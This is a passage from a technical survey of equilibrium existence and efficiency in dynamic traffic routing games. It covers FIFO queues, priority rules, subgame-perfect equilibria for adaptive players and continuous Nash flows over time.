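- If the second player takes the slow road, no queue forms. Later generations can do the same, with a total travel time of 3 per generation, which is the lowest possible.
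- If the second player joins the fast road, this creates a queue. In the worst equilibrium the queue never clears, because players depart as fast as the two roads can release them. Everyone in later generations then needs 2 steps, for a total of 4.

One early choice can therefore raise costs for all later generations, although in the long run the same number of players use each road in both cases.

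Scarsini and colleagues also study inflows that repeat periodically, as in a daily rush hour. Suppose six players depart together every third step on the same two roads. At best, three players take each road, with travel times of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, or 15 in total. In the worst equilibrium, the first six players have the same travel times but leave a queue on the fast road. Every later group has travel times of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, or 18 in total.

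Uneven departures raise the lowest total cost and the total cost in the worst equilibrium by the same amount. To spread the six departures evenly, two players would have to leave one step later and two players two steps later, a total shift of 6 steps. With two departures at every step, the lowest total cost over three steps would be 9, and the total in the worst equilibrium would be 12. The uneven departures add 6 to each, giving 15 and 18. Scarsini and colleagues prove that both costs rise by the corresponding shift in all parallel networks whose capacity equals the average inflow. They conjecture that, in other networks, the shift is an upper limit on the extra equilibrium cost.

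### Priority lists instead of FIFO

Another way to prevent loops of influence is to give up FIFO. *Competitive Packet Routing with Priority Lists* (Harks, Peis and colleagues, 2018) gives each road a list that ranks the players. At every time step, the waiting players who are highest on the list enter the road, up to its capacity, even if others have waited longer.

If all roads use the same priority list of players, a pure equilibrium exists for any combination of origins and destinations. Players choose in the order of the list, and each takes a route that is fastest given the earlier choices. A lower-ranked player can never delay a higher-ranked one, so these routes remain fastest after everyone has chosen. Best responses are easy to compute, unlike under FIFO, because a player cannot change the movements of anyone who could delay them.

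The result depends on how players enter roads in this model. Entry times are whole numbers, and each player takes up one place at the entrance for one time step. In the model of Hoefer and colleagues, by contrast, a player can occupy a road for a long time, and a higher-ranked player who arrives in the meantime must wait.

If the priority lists differ between roads, even a two-player game can lack a pure equilibrium. In an example by Harks and colleagues, two parallel roads lead to a junction, and a single road leads from there to the destination. All three roads have capacity 1 and transit time 1. Player 1 has priority on the parallel roads, and player 2 has priority on the last road.

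| First roads | Player 1 arrives | Player 2 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 2 | 3 |
| Different | 3 | 2 |

Player 1 wants to use the same first road as player 2 to delay player 2 there, while player 2 wants to use a different one. If players have different origins and destinations, deciding whether a game with such lists has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard.

In *A Priority-Based Model of Routing*, Farzad, Olver and Vetta (2008) had already found the same contrast between one ranking and separate rankings, but their model has no explicit movement over time.

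### Right of way between roads

On real roads, priority at a junction often depends on the road a driver comes from. *Nash equilibria in routing games with edge priorities* (Scheffler, Strehler and Vargas Koch, 2018) models this by ranking the incoming roads at each junction. Traffic from a higher-ranked road always goes first, even if drivers on a lower-ranked road have waited longer. FIFO applies only among players on the same road, and player numbers settle any remaining ties.

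Reaching every junction as early as possible can be a mistake under this rule, because a player may get stuck on a low-priority road. Suppose roads A, B and C lead from the origin to a junction. A loop starts and ends at the junction, and another road leads from the junction to the destination. Every road has capacity 1 and transit time 1. At the junction, traffic from the loop goes first, followed by traffic from A, B and C in that order.

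Three players start at time 0. Player 1 takes road A and arrives at time 2. If player 2 takes road B, reaches the junction at time 1 and waits there for one step, player 3 can follow player 1 on A, reach the junction at time 2 and go first. Player 2 would then arrive only at time 4. Player 2 does better by driving round the loop, returning to the junction at time 2 with the right of way and arriving at time 3. Scheffler and colleagues extend this example to k players and show that, in every pure equilibrium, one player passes the junction k − 1 times.

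They prove that a pure equilibrium always exists if all players share an origin and a destination. Players again choose one after another, but each builds a route backwards:

1. Given the earlier players' routes, find the earliest possible arrival at the destination and a last road that achieves it.
2. Among the roads that lead to the start of this road in time, choose the one with the highest priority, and plan to use it as early as possible.
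3. Continue in the same way until the route reaches the origin.

In the example, player 2 has to start along the last road at time 2. Player 2 can reach the junction by then via the loop, A, B or C, and the loop has the highest priority. To enter the loop at time 1, player 2 can use B or C, and B has the higher priority.

No later player can push in front on such a route. A player coming from the same road would have to enter it earlier, but the route already uses the earliest available time. A player coming from a different road would need one with higher priority that was available in time, and the second step would already have chosen that road. The method is efficient, but it may miss the equilibrium with the lowest total cost, because each player avoids routes on which later players could cause a delay, even if they would have no reason to.

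Cao and colleagues extend the ordering method to adaptive players, for whom it has to work in every possible state of the traffic. They use road rankings only to break ties in FIFO queues.

### How good the equilibria are

The ordering method guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is efficient. The table compares the best and worst equilibria with the lowest possible cost when n players share an origin and a destination, and Δ is the shortest possible travel time without waiting:

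| Rule | Networks | Cost | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One priority list for all roads | All | Total travel time | Optimal | At most 1 + (n − 1)/(2Δ) times the optimum |
| Right of way between roads | All | Total travel time | Can be at least (n + 1)/4 times the optimum | At most (n + 1)/2 times the optimum |
| FIFO, UFR equilibria | Chains of parallel roads | Last arrival | Ratio can approach at least e/(e − 1), about 1.58 | At most 2 times the optimum |

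For the single priority list, Harks and colleagues obtain the upper bound by letting each player follow the players ahead, so that the player in position i can always arrive by time Δ + i − 1. The bound is exact for networks with n direct routes of length Δ, connected by links that take no time. These links form part of a zigzag route, also of length Δ, that shares a road with every direct route. If everyone takes the zigzag, they arrive one step apart, although all could have arrived at time Δ by separate routes. Nobody can gain by switching to a direct route, because the higher-ranked players would delay them there too. If each road instead has its own suitably chosen list, every equilibrium in such a network is optimal when Δ = 1. A single list, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists, can therefore lead to later arrivals than separate lists, which do not guarantee one.

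With right of way between roads, even the best equilibrium can be inefficient. In a four-player example from Scheffler and colleagues, the lowest possible total travel time is 7, but the total in every equilibrium is 10. The first three players have to use a zigzag of priority roads, because a later player could overtake them on any other route.

For FIFO queues, Schmand and colleagues consider chains of parallel roads, in which each stage leads to the next junction by several roads, and all players start at time 0. They prove that the last player in a UFR equilibrium arrives at most twice as late as the last player in the best arrangement. If T is the last arrival time in the best arrangement, the argument is as follows:

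1. Remove all roads that the best arrangement does not use. The last arrival in the worst equilibrium does not become earlier, so it is enough to prove the bound for the remaining network, which has k roads in each stage.
2. In a UFR equilibrium, everyone reaches the first junction as early as possible. The last player gets there no later than the last player in the best arrangement, and so by time T.
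3. At most k players reach each later stage per time step. With k roads available, no player ever needs longer for a stage than the transit time of its slowest road. These transit times add up to at most T, because the longest route in the best arrangement uses the slowest road of every stage.

The lower bound comes from networks that narrow from stage to stage. In the simplest case, the first stage has two roads with transit time 1, and the second has a fast road with transit time 1 and a much slower road. Suppose there are 800 players and the slow road takes 402 steps. In equilibrium, two players reach the junction at every step and only one can leave by the fast road, so the queue keeps growing. Even the last player needs only 401 steps for the second stage, including the wait, so nobody takes the slow road and the last player arrives at time 801. If 199 early players took the slow road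 instead, everyone could arrive by time 602. With more stages and more players, the ratio approaches e/(e − 1), and this holds even for the best UFR equilibrium.

No such constant bound holds for the long-run travel time of endless traffic in general networks. For any even number m, Scarsini and colleagues construct a network with m nodes in which the total travel time in the worst UFR equilibrium is m − 1 times the optimum, although the best equilibrium is optimal. With four nodes, two players who depart together need 6 steps in total in the worst equilibrium and 2 in the best. Removing one road would rule out the bad equilibrium. Only the first few generations use that road, but the queues they create never clear.

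## Subgame-perfect equilibrium for adaptive players in queues

A game with adaptive players in a network of FIFO queues always has a pure SPE if the players share a destination, the network has no cycles, and rankings of the roads break ties. Cao and colleagues proved this in 2017 and published a revised version in 2021 as *Atomic Dynamic Flow Games*. Like the existence proofs for fixed-path players, their proof puts the players in an order, but it builds each path backwards from the common destination, so the players may start from different places.

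### The game and its subgames

A finite number of new players may enter at every time step, forever. Players at the front of different queues choose their next roads simultaneously, knowing the full history of every queue. Each road releases one player per step and takes one step to cross. This assumption loses no generality, because c parallel chains of t such roads can replace a road with capacity c and transit time t.

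Backward induction does not work here, mainly because several players choose at every step. Examples by Avni and colleagues show that the simultaneous game at a single step may have no pure equilibrium once it includes continuation costs. There is also no last decision if players keep entering, but this alone might be manageable, because we can bound each player's arrival time in advance and nothing after that bound matters to that player.

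The ordering method for fixed-path players under player priority requires all players to share an origin. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must be an equilibrium from every possible state of the traffic, and in most states the players are spread over the network. Each player's current queue then acts as a separate origin, even if all the players entered at the same place.

Cao and colleagues add imaginary access roads so that they can treat all states alike. A player who will enter at step 7 starts seven steps away from the network. If several players enter together, a ranking of the access roads determines who goes first. A player's location therefore includes their entry time, origin and entry rank. Every state, including the initial one, then consists of players in queues, so the same algorithm can find the players' paths in any state.

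### Listing the players from the destination backwards

For a given state, the algorithm lists the players one by one and gives each a path to the destination. It finds the next player as follows:

1. For each unlisted player, compute the earliest time at which they could reach each junction if only they and the listed players were travelling.
2. Keep the players who could reach the destination earliest. Among the last roads by which they could do so, choose the one with the highest priority.
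3. Go back to the start of this road. Keep the players who could get there earliest, and choose the highest-priority road by which they could do so. Continue in this way until the path reaches a road on which the remaining candidates are already queueing.
4. List the candidate nearest the front of that queue, together with the path.

With infinitely many players, the list is infinite, but finding each entry takes finitely many steps because players who are far enough away cannot be next.

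An example of Cao and colleagues shows the algorithm at work. Nine players can reach the destination by a northern or a southern way. Each way has a junction, with a final road from there to the destination. A busy road, with three players in its queue, and an empty quiet road lead into each junction. The other three players, i, j and k, are about to choose north or south, and have no choices after that:

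- Player k can reach either busy road at time 2. The last of the three queueing players is just starting, so k waits one step and reaches the junction at time 4.
- Player i can reach either busy road at time 3 and the junction at time 4, or at time 5 if k has taken the same road.
- Player j uses the quiet roads and can reach either junction at time 4.

Each of the three would reach the destination at time 5 if not delayed further. The busy road has priority over the quiet one at the northern junction, and the quiet road has priority at the southern junction. At the destination, the southern road ranks above the northern one, but this ranking only breaks ties in the algorithm because nobody queues there.

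The algorithm lists the six queueing players first, since they arrive by time 4, and then the other three:

| Next player | Earliest possible arrival | Why this player and this path | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| j | 5 for i, j and k | All three could use the southern final road, but only j can enter it from the quiet road, which has priority | South |
| k | 5 for i and k | Both would have to use the northern busy road, and k gets there first | North |
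| i | 6 | Either way takes until time 6, and the southern final road ranks higher | South |

### Why players lower on the list cannot interfere

Call the player in nth place on the list player n. Let τₙ(v) be the earliest time at which player n could reach junction v, given the paths of the players higher on the list. Suppose that players 1 to n follow their paths, and let m be any player further down. The dominance lemma states that the actual arrival times t satisfy

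tₙ(v) = τₙ(v) ≤ tₘ(v)

at every junction v on player n's path, whatever the players further down do. Nobody further down can delay player n or reach any of these junctions sooner.

The proof is by induction on n:

1. Suppose the lemma holds for players 1 to n − 1. Their timetable is then the same whatever the others do, so they affect everyone else in a fixed way.
2. The remaining players can only slow each other down. Any of them travels a given path fastest when nobody else is present except players 1 to n − 1.
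3. Suppose that some player m gets ahead of player n, and let x be the junction where this first happens. Then m reached x earlier than n, or at the same time by a road with higher priority. (If both started in the same queue, m was ahead of n there.)
4. By step 2, m could reach x at least as early if only players 1 to n − 1 were present. From x, m could follow player n's path and reach every later junction, including the destination, no later than n.
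5. The algorithm would then have preferred m. Working back from the destination, it would have found m at least as good as n at every junction after x, and better at x itself. This is a contradiction.

This argument requires a common destination because the rival copies the last part of a route, whereas with a common origin a player can copy the first part of a rival's route. The argument also relies on FIFO, because m must keep its lead at x through the later queues. In the game of Scheffler and colleagues, right of way matters more than waiting time, so a player who reaches a junction first may still leave it last.

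### From lists to strategies

In equilibrium, each player's strategy is to rerun the algorithm at every step and take the next road on their assigned path. If everyone does this, the next run produces the same list, minus the players who have arrived, and gives the others the rest of their current paths. The players therefore complete the paths they received at the beginning.

If player n deviates, starting from any state and in any number of later decisions, players 1 to n − 1 keep their places on the list and their paths. Players further down may react, but they cannot make player n faster. Player n therefore cannot arrive before τₙ, the arrival time on the original path. Since this holds from every state, the strategies form an SPE.

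These strategies depend only on the current state. In the resulting traffic, no player could reach any junction on their path earlier by unilaterally changing route, and no group of players could all gain by deviating together.

The paths for the initial state also form a pure Nash equilibrium if players must commit to their routes at the start. With edge priority and a common destination, fixed-path players therefore have a pure equilibrium even if their origins differ.

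### The cycle under player priority

Suppose that a permanent ranking of the players breaks ties instead, with i first, j second and k third. In the example with nine players, k can still get onto a busy road before i. At the junctions, however, i now goes before j, and j before k. Each of the three can delay one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors:

| Players who go the same way | i arrives | j arrives | k arrives | Who gains by switching |
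|---|---|---|---|---|
| i and j | 5 | 6 | 5 | j |
| j and k | 5 | 5 | 6 | k |
| i and k | 6 | 5 | 5 | i |
| All three | 7 | 5 | 6 | i or k |

There are two ways to go, so at least two of the three players always go the same way, and someone always wants to switch. The players choose simultaneously and only once, so this subgame has no pure equilibrium. It has a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses each way with probability 1/2. Players i, j and k then arrive at times 5.75, 5.25 and 5.5 on average, so player i does worst despite ranking highest.

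Access roads of suitable lengths could bring all nine players into this state from a common origin, so a game with one origin, one destination and player priority may have no pure SPE. If the same players had to fix their routes at the start, a pure Nash equilibrium would exist by the ordering argument.

*Atomic Dynamic Flow Games* traces the difference to two kinds of advantage, location and rank. Player k is ahead of i by location, while i is ahead of j, and j ahead of k, by rank. With fixed routes from one origin, the two advantages agree because an earlier entrant also has the higher rank and can keep the lead by choosing a fast enough route. When players are in different places, location and rank may conflict. Under edge priority, the road a player comes from breaks the tie, so rank becomes part of location and the players have a single order.

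### Nash equilibria of fixed-path players under edge priority

Edge priority also limits how players can affect each other in the fixed-path game. Cao and colleagues prove that if a player can change someone else's arrival time at a junction by switching routes, the player could also reach that junction before the other ever would, or at the same time by a road with at least equal priority.

This is false under player priority. In the nine-player example, suppose i and j go north and k goes south. If k switches to the north, k delays i on the busy road, and j reaches the destination at time 5 instead of 6. Yet k cannot get onto the northern final road before j.

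Under edge priority, a player who reaches a junction as early as possible finds only people ahead whom no change of route could have affected. It therefore never hurts to reach a junction earlier, and a method like Dijkstra's algorithm finds a best response. If τ(v) is the earliest time at which the player can reach v, then

τ(v) = the smallest value, over all roads from some u to v, of τ(u) + 1 + the number of players ahead on that road.

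The players ahead are those already in the queue at time τ(u) and those who join it at that moment from a higher-priority road. With finitely many players, the calculation takes polynomial time, whatever routes the others have chosen. In the game of Hoefer and colleagues, where a ranking of the players breaks ties, the same problem is NP-hard.

The proofs for player priority establish good properties only for particular equilibria, such as those in which everyone takes a uniformly fastest route. With edge priority, every pure Nash equilibrium of the fixed-path game has them. To show this, Cao and colleagues divide the players into batches according to when they reach the destination in the equilibrium:

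- **Independence.** If a batch and all earlier batches keep to their routes, later batches cannot change their arrival time at any junction.
- **Optimality.** If the earlier batches keep to their routes, no choice of routes by the remaining players could bring any of them to the destination before the next batch's arrival time.
- **Global FIFO.** A player who is ahead of another at any junction, including the origin, reaches the destination no later than the other.

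Every equilibrium is therefore strong. The proof is the same as for greedy routes, except that it uses a member of the deviating group's earliest batch instead of the group's highest-ranked member. In particular, every equilibrium is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other set of routes would let every player arrive earlier.

Overtaking can still happen along the way. In an example from *Atomic Dynamic Flow Games*, player 1 enters one step before player 2 but takes a longer route to a junction, so player 2 gets there first. They then use different roads and both arrive at time 6, the earliest possible. Under global FIFO, a player who overtakes an earlier entrant can arrive no earlier than that entrant.

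A strong equilibrium also does not have to keep total travel time low. In another example from the same work, removing an initial queue can make traffic permanently slower. Three players enter at every step, and three others are initially queued on one road. With this queue, each entering player has a travel time of 4 in every equilibrium. Without it, the first players may choose different routes, and there is an equilibrium in which the three players who enter together at each later step need 4, 4 and 5 steps.

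### Blocking that costs nothing

Adaptive players can reach outcomes that would not be Nash equilibria if each player had to choose a fixed path. Cao and colleagues show this with two players who enter a network at the same time, with player 1 ahead of player 2. Roads lead from the origin to a left, a middle and a right junction. The junctions lead to a left gate and a right gate, each with one road to the destination. The left junction leads only to the left gate, the right junction only to the right gate, and the middle junction to both. Traffic from the middle junction has priority at each gate.

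Player 1 takes the middle road and then heads for whichever gate player 2 is approaching. They reach the gate together, and player 2 waits one step, so player 1's travel time is 3 and player 2's is 4. Player 2 could instead follow player 1 onto the middle road, but would have to wait there and would also need 4 steps.

This is the outcome of an SPE. Player 1 needs 3 steps through either gate, which is the shortest possible time, so blocking player 2 is a best response. Player 2 needs 4 steps whatever they do. With fixed paths, player 1 could not react, so player 2 would switch to the other gate and arrive after 3 steps. The fixed-path game has six pure Nash equilibria, and both players need 3 steps in all of them.

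The blocking depends on a tie, as does the scenic walk in Groenland and Schäfer's bicycle example. If player 1 preferred one gate even slightly, player 2 could use the other without being blocked.

### Every fixed-path equilibrium is an SPE outcome

The converse does hold, because for every pure Nash equilibrium of the fixed-path game, Cao and colleagues construct an SPE in which adaptive players take the same routes. The six equilibria of the blocking example are therefore also SPE outcomes.

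Having players follow the equilibrium routes until someone deviates, and then follow the algorithm's lists, does not guarantee an equilibrium. The algorithm might give players in earlier batches different routes with the same arrival times. This could clear the way for a player from a later batch, who would then gain by deviating.

To prevent this, the strategies preserve as much of the original equilibrium as possible. After a deviation, all batches before the deviator's keep their routes. Nobody else can affect these players, by the independence property, so the algorithm can treat their timetable as fixed and find new paths for the rest. The deviator still faces the same earlier batches and, by the optimality property, cannot arrive sooner by deviating. The strategies must depend on the history of play, because players may need different plans in the same state depending on how it arose.

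The same SPE also works for drivers who revise their route only occasionally, which *Atomic Dynamic Flow Games* calls hybrid players. Each has a plan for the rest of the trip and, at each junction, gets a chance to change it with a certain probability, which may differ between players and junctions. If this probability is always 0, they are fixed-path players, and if it is always 1, they are adaptive. In the SPE, nobody wants to change their plan when they get the chance, so the traffic is the same for all probabilities.

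### Whether queues stay bounded

If players keep entering forever, an equilibrium may exist in which queues grow without limit. Such growth is unavoidable if more players enter per step than the network's capacity, which is the smallest number of roads (each releasing one player per step) whose removal would cut off the destination from the origin. If the inflow never exceeds the capacity, the question is whether selfish route choice can still make the queues grow forever.

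Cao, Chen, Chen and Wang, in *Bounding Residence Times for Atomic Dynamic Routings*, prove that a series-parallel network with one origin, one destination and m roads never contains more than (12m)^m players in equilibrium. A series-parallel network is built from single roads by repeatedly joining two networks end to end or side by side. For ten roads the bound is about 6 × 10²⁰, so the result is useful for showing that a finite bound exists, not for estimating real queues.

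The theorem covers fixed-path players under three rules. It applies to every pure Nash equilibrium under FIFO with edge priority. It applies only to uniformly fastest route equilibria under FIFO with player priority, or under one priority list for all roads. Scarsini and colleagues had already shown that queues stay bounded in such equilibria under FIFO with player priority, but only for chains of parallel roads with periodic inflows.

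Part of the proof holds for any traffic, even if the players choose their routes at random. If no later entrant leaves before a given player, that player's time in the network is at most the length of the longest route plus the number of players present when they entered. Cao and colleagues prove this by following imaginary tokens that travel with the players and pass from one to another. The tokens move more regularly than the players, so their exit times are easier to calculate.

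The rest of the proof shows that selfish players spread out over the network:

1. Suppose two parts of the network lie side by side and contain n₁ and n₂ players. If at most D roads lead into any junction and the longest route has L roads, then n₁ ≤ D(L + n₂ + 1). With D = 2 and L = 3, for example, one part can contain at most eight players while the other is empty.
2. If the imbalance were greater, the last player to enter the crowded part could have used the other part and overtaken someone from an earlier batch. Under these equilibria, that is impossible.
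3. When enough players have built up, there is therefore a queue on every road of a smallest cut. As many players then cross the cut per step as the network can carry, which is at least as many as enter, so the number of players before the cut stops growing.

In more general networks, players on one of two routes may turn off before the routes meet again. One route can then be crowded at its start while the other is empty, so the comparison in the first step fails. It is also unclear which cut would have a queue on every road.

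For adaptive players, Cao and colleagues prove that queues stay bounded in every SPE if each intermediate junction has at least as many roads out as roads in. The proof starts near the destination and works backwards. If the queues beyond a junction are bounded, the queues on the roads out of it cannot differ much in length, because players would choose the shorter ones. When many players are waiting on these roads, each road therefore has a queue and releases one player per step. At most one player per step arrives by each road in, so the total number waiting cannot keep growing.

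On series-parallel networks, the results for fixed-path players guarantee that some SPE has bounded queues, since every fixed-path equilibrium is an SPE outcome. But they do not rule out other SPEs, perhaps with blocking, in which queues grow forever.

### Several destinations, cycles and limited information

As of December 2026, no paper appears to have proved that a pure SPE exists for adaptive players in these queues when the players have several destinations, the network has cycles, or players see only part of the traffic.

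With several destinations, the dominance proof fails because a player who gets ahead of another cannot always follow the other's path to the end. Even fixed-path players may then have no pure equilibrium under FIFO. Wang restores existence for fixed-path players by using destination priorities. These priorities might also help with adaptive players, but there an equilibrium would have to exist in every subgame.

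Cycles may be less of an obstacle to existence, because the dominance proof compares arrival times and driving in a circle never brings a player to a junction sooner. But adaptive players in a network with cycles might drive round forever, whereas without cycles every player is certain to arrive, whatever they do. The proof about how players affect each other's arrival times also relies on ordering the junctions so that every road leads forward, which is impossible in a network with cycles.

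The model's least realistic assumption is perhaps how much players know. To run the algorithm, they must know every queue in the network and when and where future players will enter. A driver who sees only the nearest queues cannot run it. Subgame perfection also becomes a weaker requirement when drivers cannot observe the whole network. A subgame cannot split an information set, so few parts of the game tree may qualify as subgames, and a Nash equilibrium that depends on an implausible threat can then count as subgame-perfect.

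## Continuous traffic: equilibrium by fixed points and by extension in time

If traffic is a continuous flow, a Nash equilibrium exists in networks of FIFO queues even with several origins and destinations, a setting in which atomic players may have no pure equilibrium. An atomic player must take a single route, so two players can keep switching routes in response to each other forever. A continuous flow can split between routes in any proportion, which allows a fixed-point argument like Nash's to work without randomization. If all players share an origin and a destination, a second method constructs the equilibrium forward in time.

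### The fluid queue

In the continuous version of the deterministic queue, traffic is infinitely divisible. Each road again has a capacity ν and a fixed transit time τ, but the capacity is now a rate, such as one car per minute. If traffic enters a road at rate f, the queue changes at rate f − ν, except that an empty queue cannot shrink. Traffic leaves the queue at rate ν while there is a queue, and otherwise at the smaller of f and ν. A driver who joins a queue of length z waits for time z/ν and then takes time τ to reach the far end.

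For example, suppose cars arrive at a bridge at two per minute for one minute, and the bridge has a capacity of one car per minute and a transit time of two minutes. The queue grows to one car by minute 1 and disappears by minute 2. A driver who arrives at minute 1 waits one minute and reaches the far end at minute 4. Vickrey's bottleneck is a single queue of this kind.

Ronald Koch and Martin Skutella introduced the corresponding equilibrium for networks, the Nash flow over time. For a driver who enters at time θ, let ℓᵥ(θ) be the earliest time the driver could reach junction v, given the queues the driver would meet on the way. A road from v to w is active for this driver if it is the last road of a quickest route to w. In a Nash flow over time, drivers use only roads that are active for them. They therefore have to anticipate queues that don't exist yet when they set out, as commuters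 might learn to do by making the same trip every day.

*Dynamic Equilibria in Fluid Queueing Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Larré, 2014) gives a condition equivalent to equilibrium for networks with a single origin and destination. For every road from v to w and every θ, the traffic that has entered the road by time ℓᵥ(θ) equals the traffic that has left it by time ℓ_w(θ). Drivers who enter the network earlier thus stay ahead at every junction, so later traffic never affects them. This property, called network-wide FIFO, allows the equilibrium to be constructed in the order in which drivers enter.

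### Thin flows

Koch and Skutella describe a Nash flow by its rates of change. For drivers who enter around time θ, xₑ is the rate at which they choose road e, and λᵥ is the rate at which the earliest arrival time at junction v rises with the entry time. If λᵥ = 2, a driver who enters one minute later reaches v two minutes later.

For an active road e from v to w, define

ρₑ = xₑ/νₑ if the road has a queue, and ρₑ = max(λᵥ, xₑ/νₑ) if it has none.

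With a queue, the drivers who enter the network within one minute take xₑ/νₑ minutes to get out of it. Without a queue, they stay as spread out as they were at v, unless they exceed the capacity. A thin flow meets three conditions:

- The rates xₑ form an ordinary static flow from the origin to the destination, equal in total to the inflow, on active roads only.
- λ is 1 at the origin.
- At every other junction w, λ_w is the smallest ρₑ among the active roads into w, and every road that carries traffic into w attains this minimum.

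Cominetti and colleagues prove that a thin flow exists for every combination of active roads and queues. For each static flow x, they compute the rates λ and assign to x the set of all static flows that avoid the roads on which ρₑ is above the minimum. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some x belongs to the set assigned to it, and this x is a thin flow.

### Extending the equilibrium step by step

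A thin flow describes the equilibrium only for as long as the same roads are active and the same roads have queues. The construction therefore proceeds in phases:

1. Determine which roads are active and which have queues for the drivers entering now.
2. Find a thin flow, and let all arrival times change at its rates λ.
3. Stop when an inactive road becomes active or a queue disappears, and return to the first step.

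Suppose two cars per minute leave a town for a port. They can take a bridge with capacity 1 and transit time 2, or a ring road with capacity 2 and transit time 3.

| Entry time | Rate on the bridge | Rate on the ring road | λ at the port | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes 0 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Rises from 2 to 3 |
| After minute 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At first only the bridge is active, and λ at the port is max(1, 2/1) = 2. After a minute, the wait at the bridge is one minute, so both roads take 3 minutes. For both to carry traffic, the rates must satisfy x₁/1 = max(1, x₂/2) and x₁ + x₂ = 2, which gives one car per minute on each road. The queue at the bridge then stays the same length, so the second phase never ends.

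With an inflow of four cars per minute, the ring road becomes active after 20 seconds. The rates in the second phase are 4/3 on the bridge and 8/3 on the ring road, and λ is 4/3. Both queues keep growing, and leaving a minute later adds 20 seconds to the travel time.

Every phase has a positive length, but infinitely many phases might occur before some finite time. Arrival times never decrease as the entry time increases, and they grow at bounded rates, so they have a limit at that point and the construction can restart from there. Cominetti and colleagues conclude that an equilibrium exists for all time for any piecewise constant inflow. The construction can also serve as an algorithm, although their method of finding a thin flow takes exponential time.

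### Uniqueness, continuity and the long run

Cominetti and colleagues show that the rates λ are unique, although the traffic itself may not be, because drivers can divide in any way between two identical roads with enough capacity. Suppose two thin flows x and y with the same active roads and queues have different rates, and let S be the set of junctions where λ is higher under x.

1. A road out of S carries no more traffic under x than under y. If it carried more, λ would also be higher at its far end, which would then belong to S. By similar reasoning, a road into S carries no less under x.
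2. The net flow out of S is the same for x and y, so each of these roads must carry the same amount in both. Roads into S can carry nothing, because otherwise λ at their far end would be at least as high under y.
3. Active roads form no cycles, so S contains a junction whose active incoming roads all start outside S. These roads carry no traffic. If one of them had a queue, λ at the junction would be zero under x, which cannot be the higher value. Without queues, λ at the junction is the lowest λ at the start of any of these roads, and this is no higher under x. Both cases contradict the choice of S.

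It follows that arrival times are the same in all equilibria whose flow rates are continuous from the right. Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch (2024), in *Convergence of Approximate and Packet Routing Equilibria to Nash Flows Over Time*, report a stronger result from their earlier work for constant inflow. Arrival times are then unique without this restriction and depend continuously on the starting point, so a small change in the initial queues has only a small effect on arrival times, however far ahead we look. Chen, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Network Topology That Excludes Braesss paradox and Maintains Monotonicity*, avoid assuming uniqueness for inflows that vary arbitrarily over time.

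*Long term behavior of dynamic equilibria in fluid queuing networks* (2021) proves that if the inflow is constant and at most the capacity of a minimum cut, then in every equilibrium all queues stay constant after some finite time. This is not obvious, because drivers who entered at different times may reach a cut together after different delays, so the flow across it can temporarily exceed the cut's capacity by any factor. A queue may also vanish and later return.

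If the inflow u exceeds the minimum-cut capacity C, some queues must grow forever. The travel time then eventually rises at the constant rate u/C − 1, according to *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time* (Dahlmeier, Paschmanns and colleagues, 2026). In the two-road example with an inflow of 4, the minimum cut has capacity 3, so the formula gives the rate of 1/3 found above.

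### Fixed points for several origins and destinations

With several origins, a driver who sets out later but closer to a queue may get into it first. The best route can therefore depend on traffic that has not yet entered the network, and we can no longer construct the equilibrium in order of entry. Cominetti and colleagues instead find the whole equilibrium at once:

1. Traffic enters during a fixed, finite period. A candidate solution specifies how much traffic enters each route at each moment. These candidates form a convex set, since any average of two candidates is also a candidate.
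2. Network loading turns the candidate into queues and travel times. If every road takes at least a minute to cross, the traffic up to now determines what reaches the next junctions during the coming minute, so the calculation can advance minute by minute.
3. The aim is to find a candidate h such that, if we hold all travel times fixed at those that h produces, no other candidate has a lower total travel time. This condition is called a variational inequality.
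4. A general theorem guarantees a solution if travel times depend continuously on the candidate.

The solution is an equilibrium. If some traffic were on a route slower than another at the same departure time, moving it to the faster route would lower the total, which contradicts the third step.

The continuity condition is demanding because it must hold even for candidates that are close only on average. Suppose traffic enters a road at a steady one car per minute, which equals the road's capacity, so no queue forms. If the rate instead alternates every second between two cars per minute and zero, it always differs from the steady rate by one car per minute, but the queue never exceeds 1/60 of a car. A queue depends on accumulated traffic, which smooths out rapid changes, and Cominetti and colleagues use this to prove continuity.

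The proof requires a positive transit time on every road, while the step-by-step construction allows some to be zero. The proof also gives no practical way to compute the equilibrium. *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch, 2025) points out that arrival times may no longer be unique with several origins and destinations.

Meunier and Wagner (2008), in *Dynamic assignment*, had already proved existence in a more general model, in which drivers may also choose when to leave. Drivers can have different preferences over routes and departure times, and an equilibrium is a distribution of drivers over their possible choices. A theorem by Khan on games with a continuum of players guarantees an equilibrium if the travel time of every route depends continuously on everyone's choices. Meunier and Wagner derive this from five assumptions about single roads:

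- Travel times depend continuously on the traffic that enters.
- There is a positive minimum travel time.
- A finite amount of traffic cannot cause unlimited delay.
- If any traffic enters between two moments, a driver who enters at the later moment leaves strictly later.
- Travel time depends only on traffic that has already entered.

The fourth assumption is weaker than in some earlier proofs, which required that drivers who enter later always exit strictly later. Fluid queues violate that requirement. In the bridge example, a driver who joins the queue at minute 1 and one who arrives at minute 2 both start across at minute 2, because nobody enters in between. Cominetti and colleagues confirm that Meunier and Wagner's theorem covers fluid queues as long as the inflow rate is bounded over any finite period. The theorem therefore extends Vickrey's choice of departure times from one bottleneck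 to whole networks.

### What happens when costs jump

Neither theorem covers every delay rule. In 2009 Elliot Anshelevich and Satish Ukkusuri gave an example of a dynamic routing game with no equilibrium under a different rule.

*Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* (2021) gives a simpler example of why the fixed-point method needs continuity. A continuous mass of drivers chooses between two roads. The first road costs 1 if it carries less than half of the traffic, and 2 otherwise. The second costs 1 if it carries at most half, and 2 otherwise.

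| Share of traffic on the first road | Cost of the first road | Cost of the second road | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 1 | 2 | Drivers on the second road |
| Exactly half | 2 | 1 | Drivers on the first road |
| More than half | 2 | 1 | Drivers on the first road |

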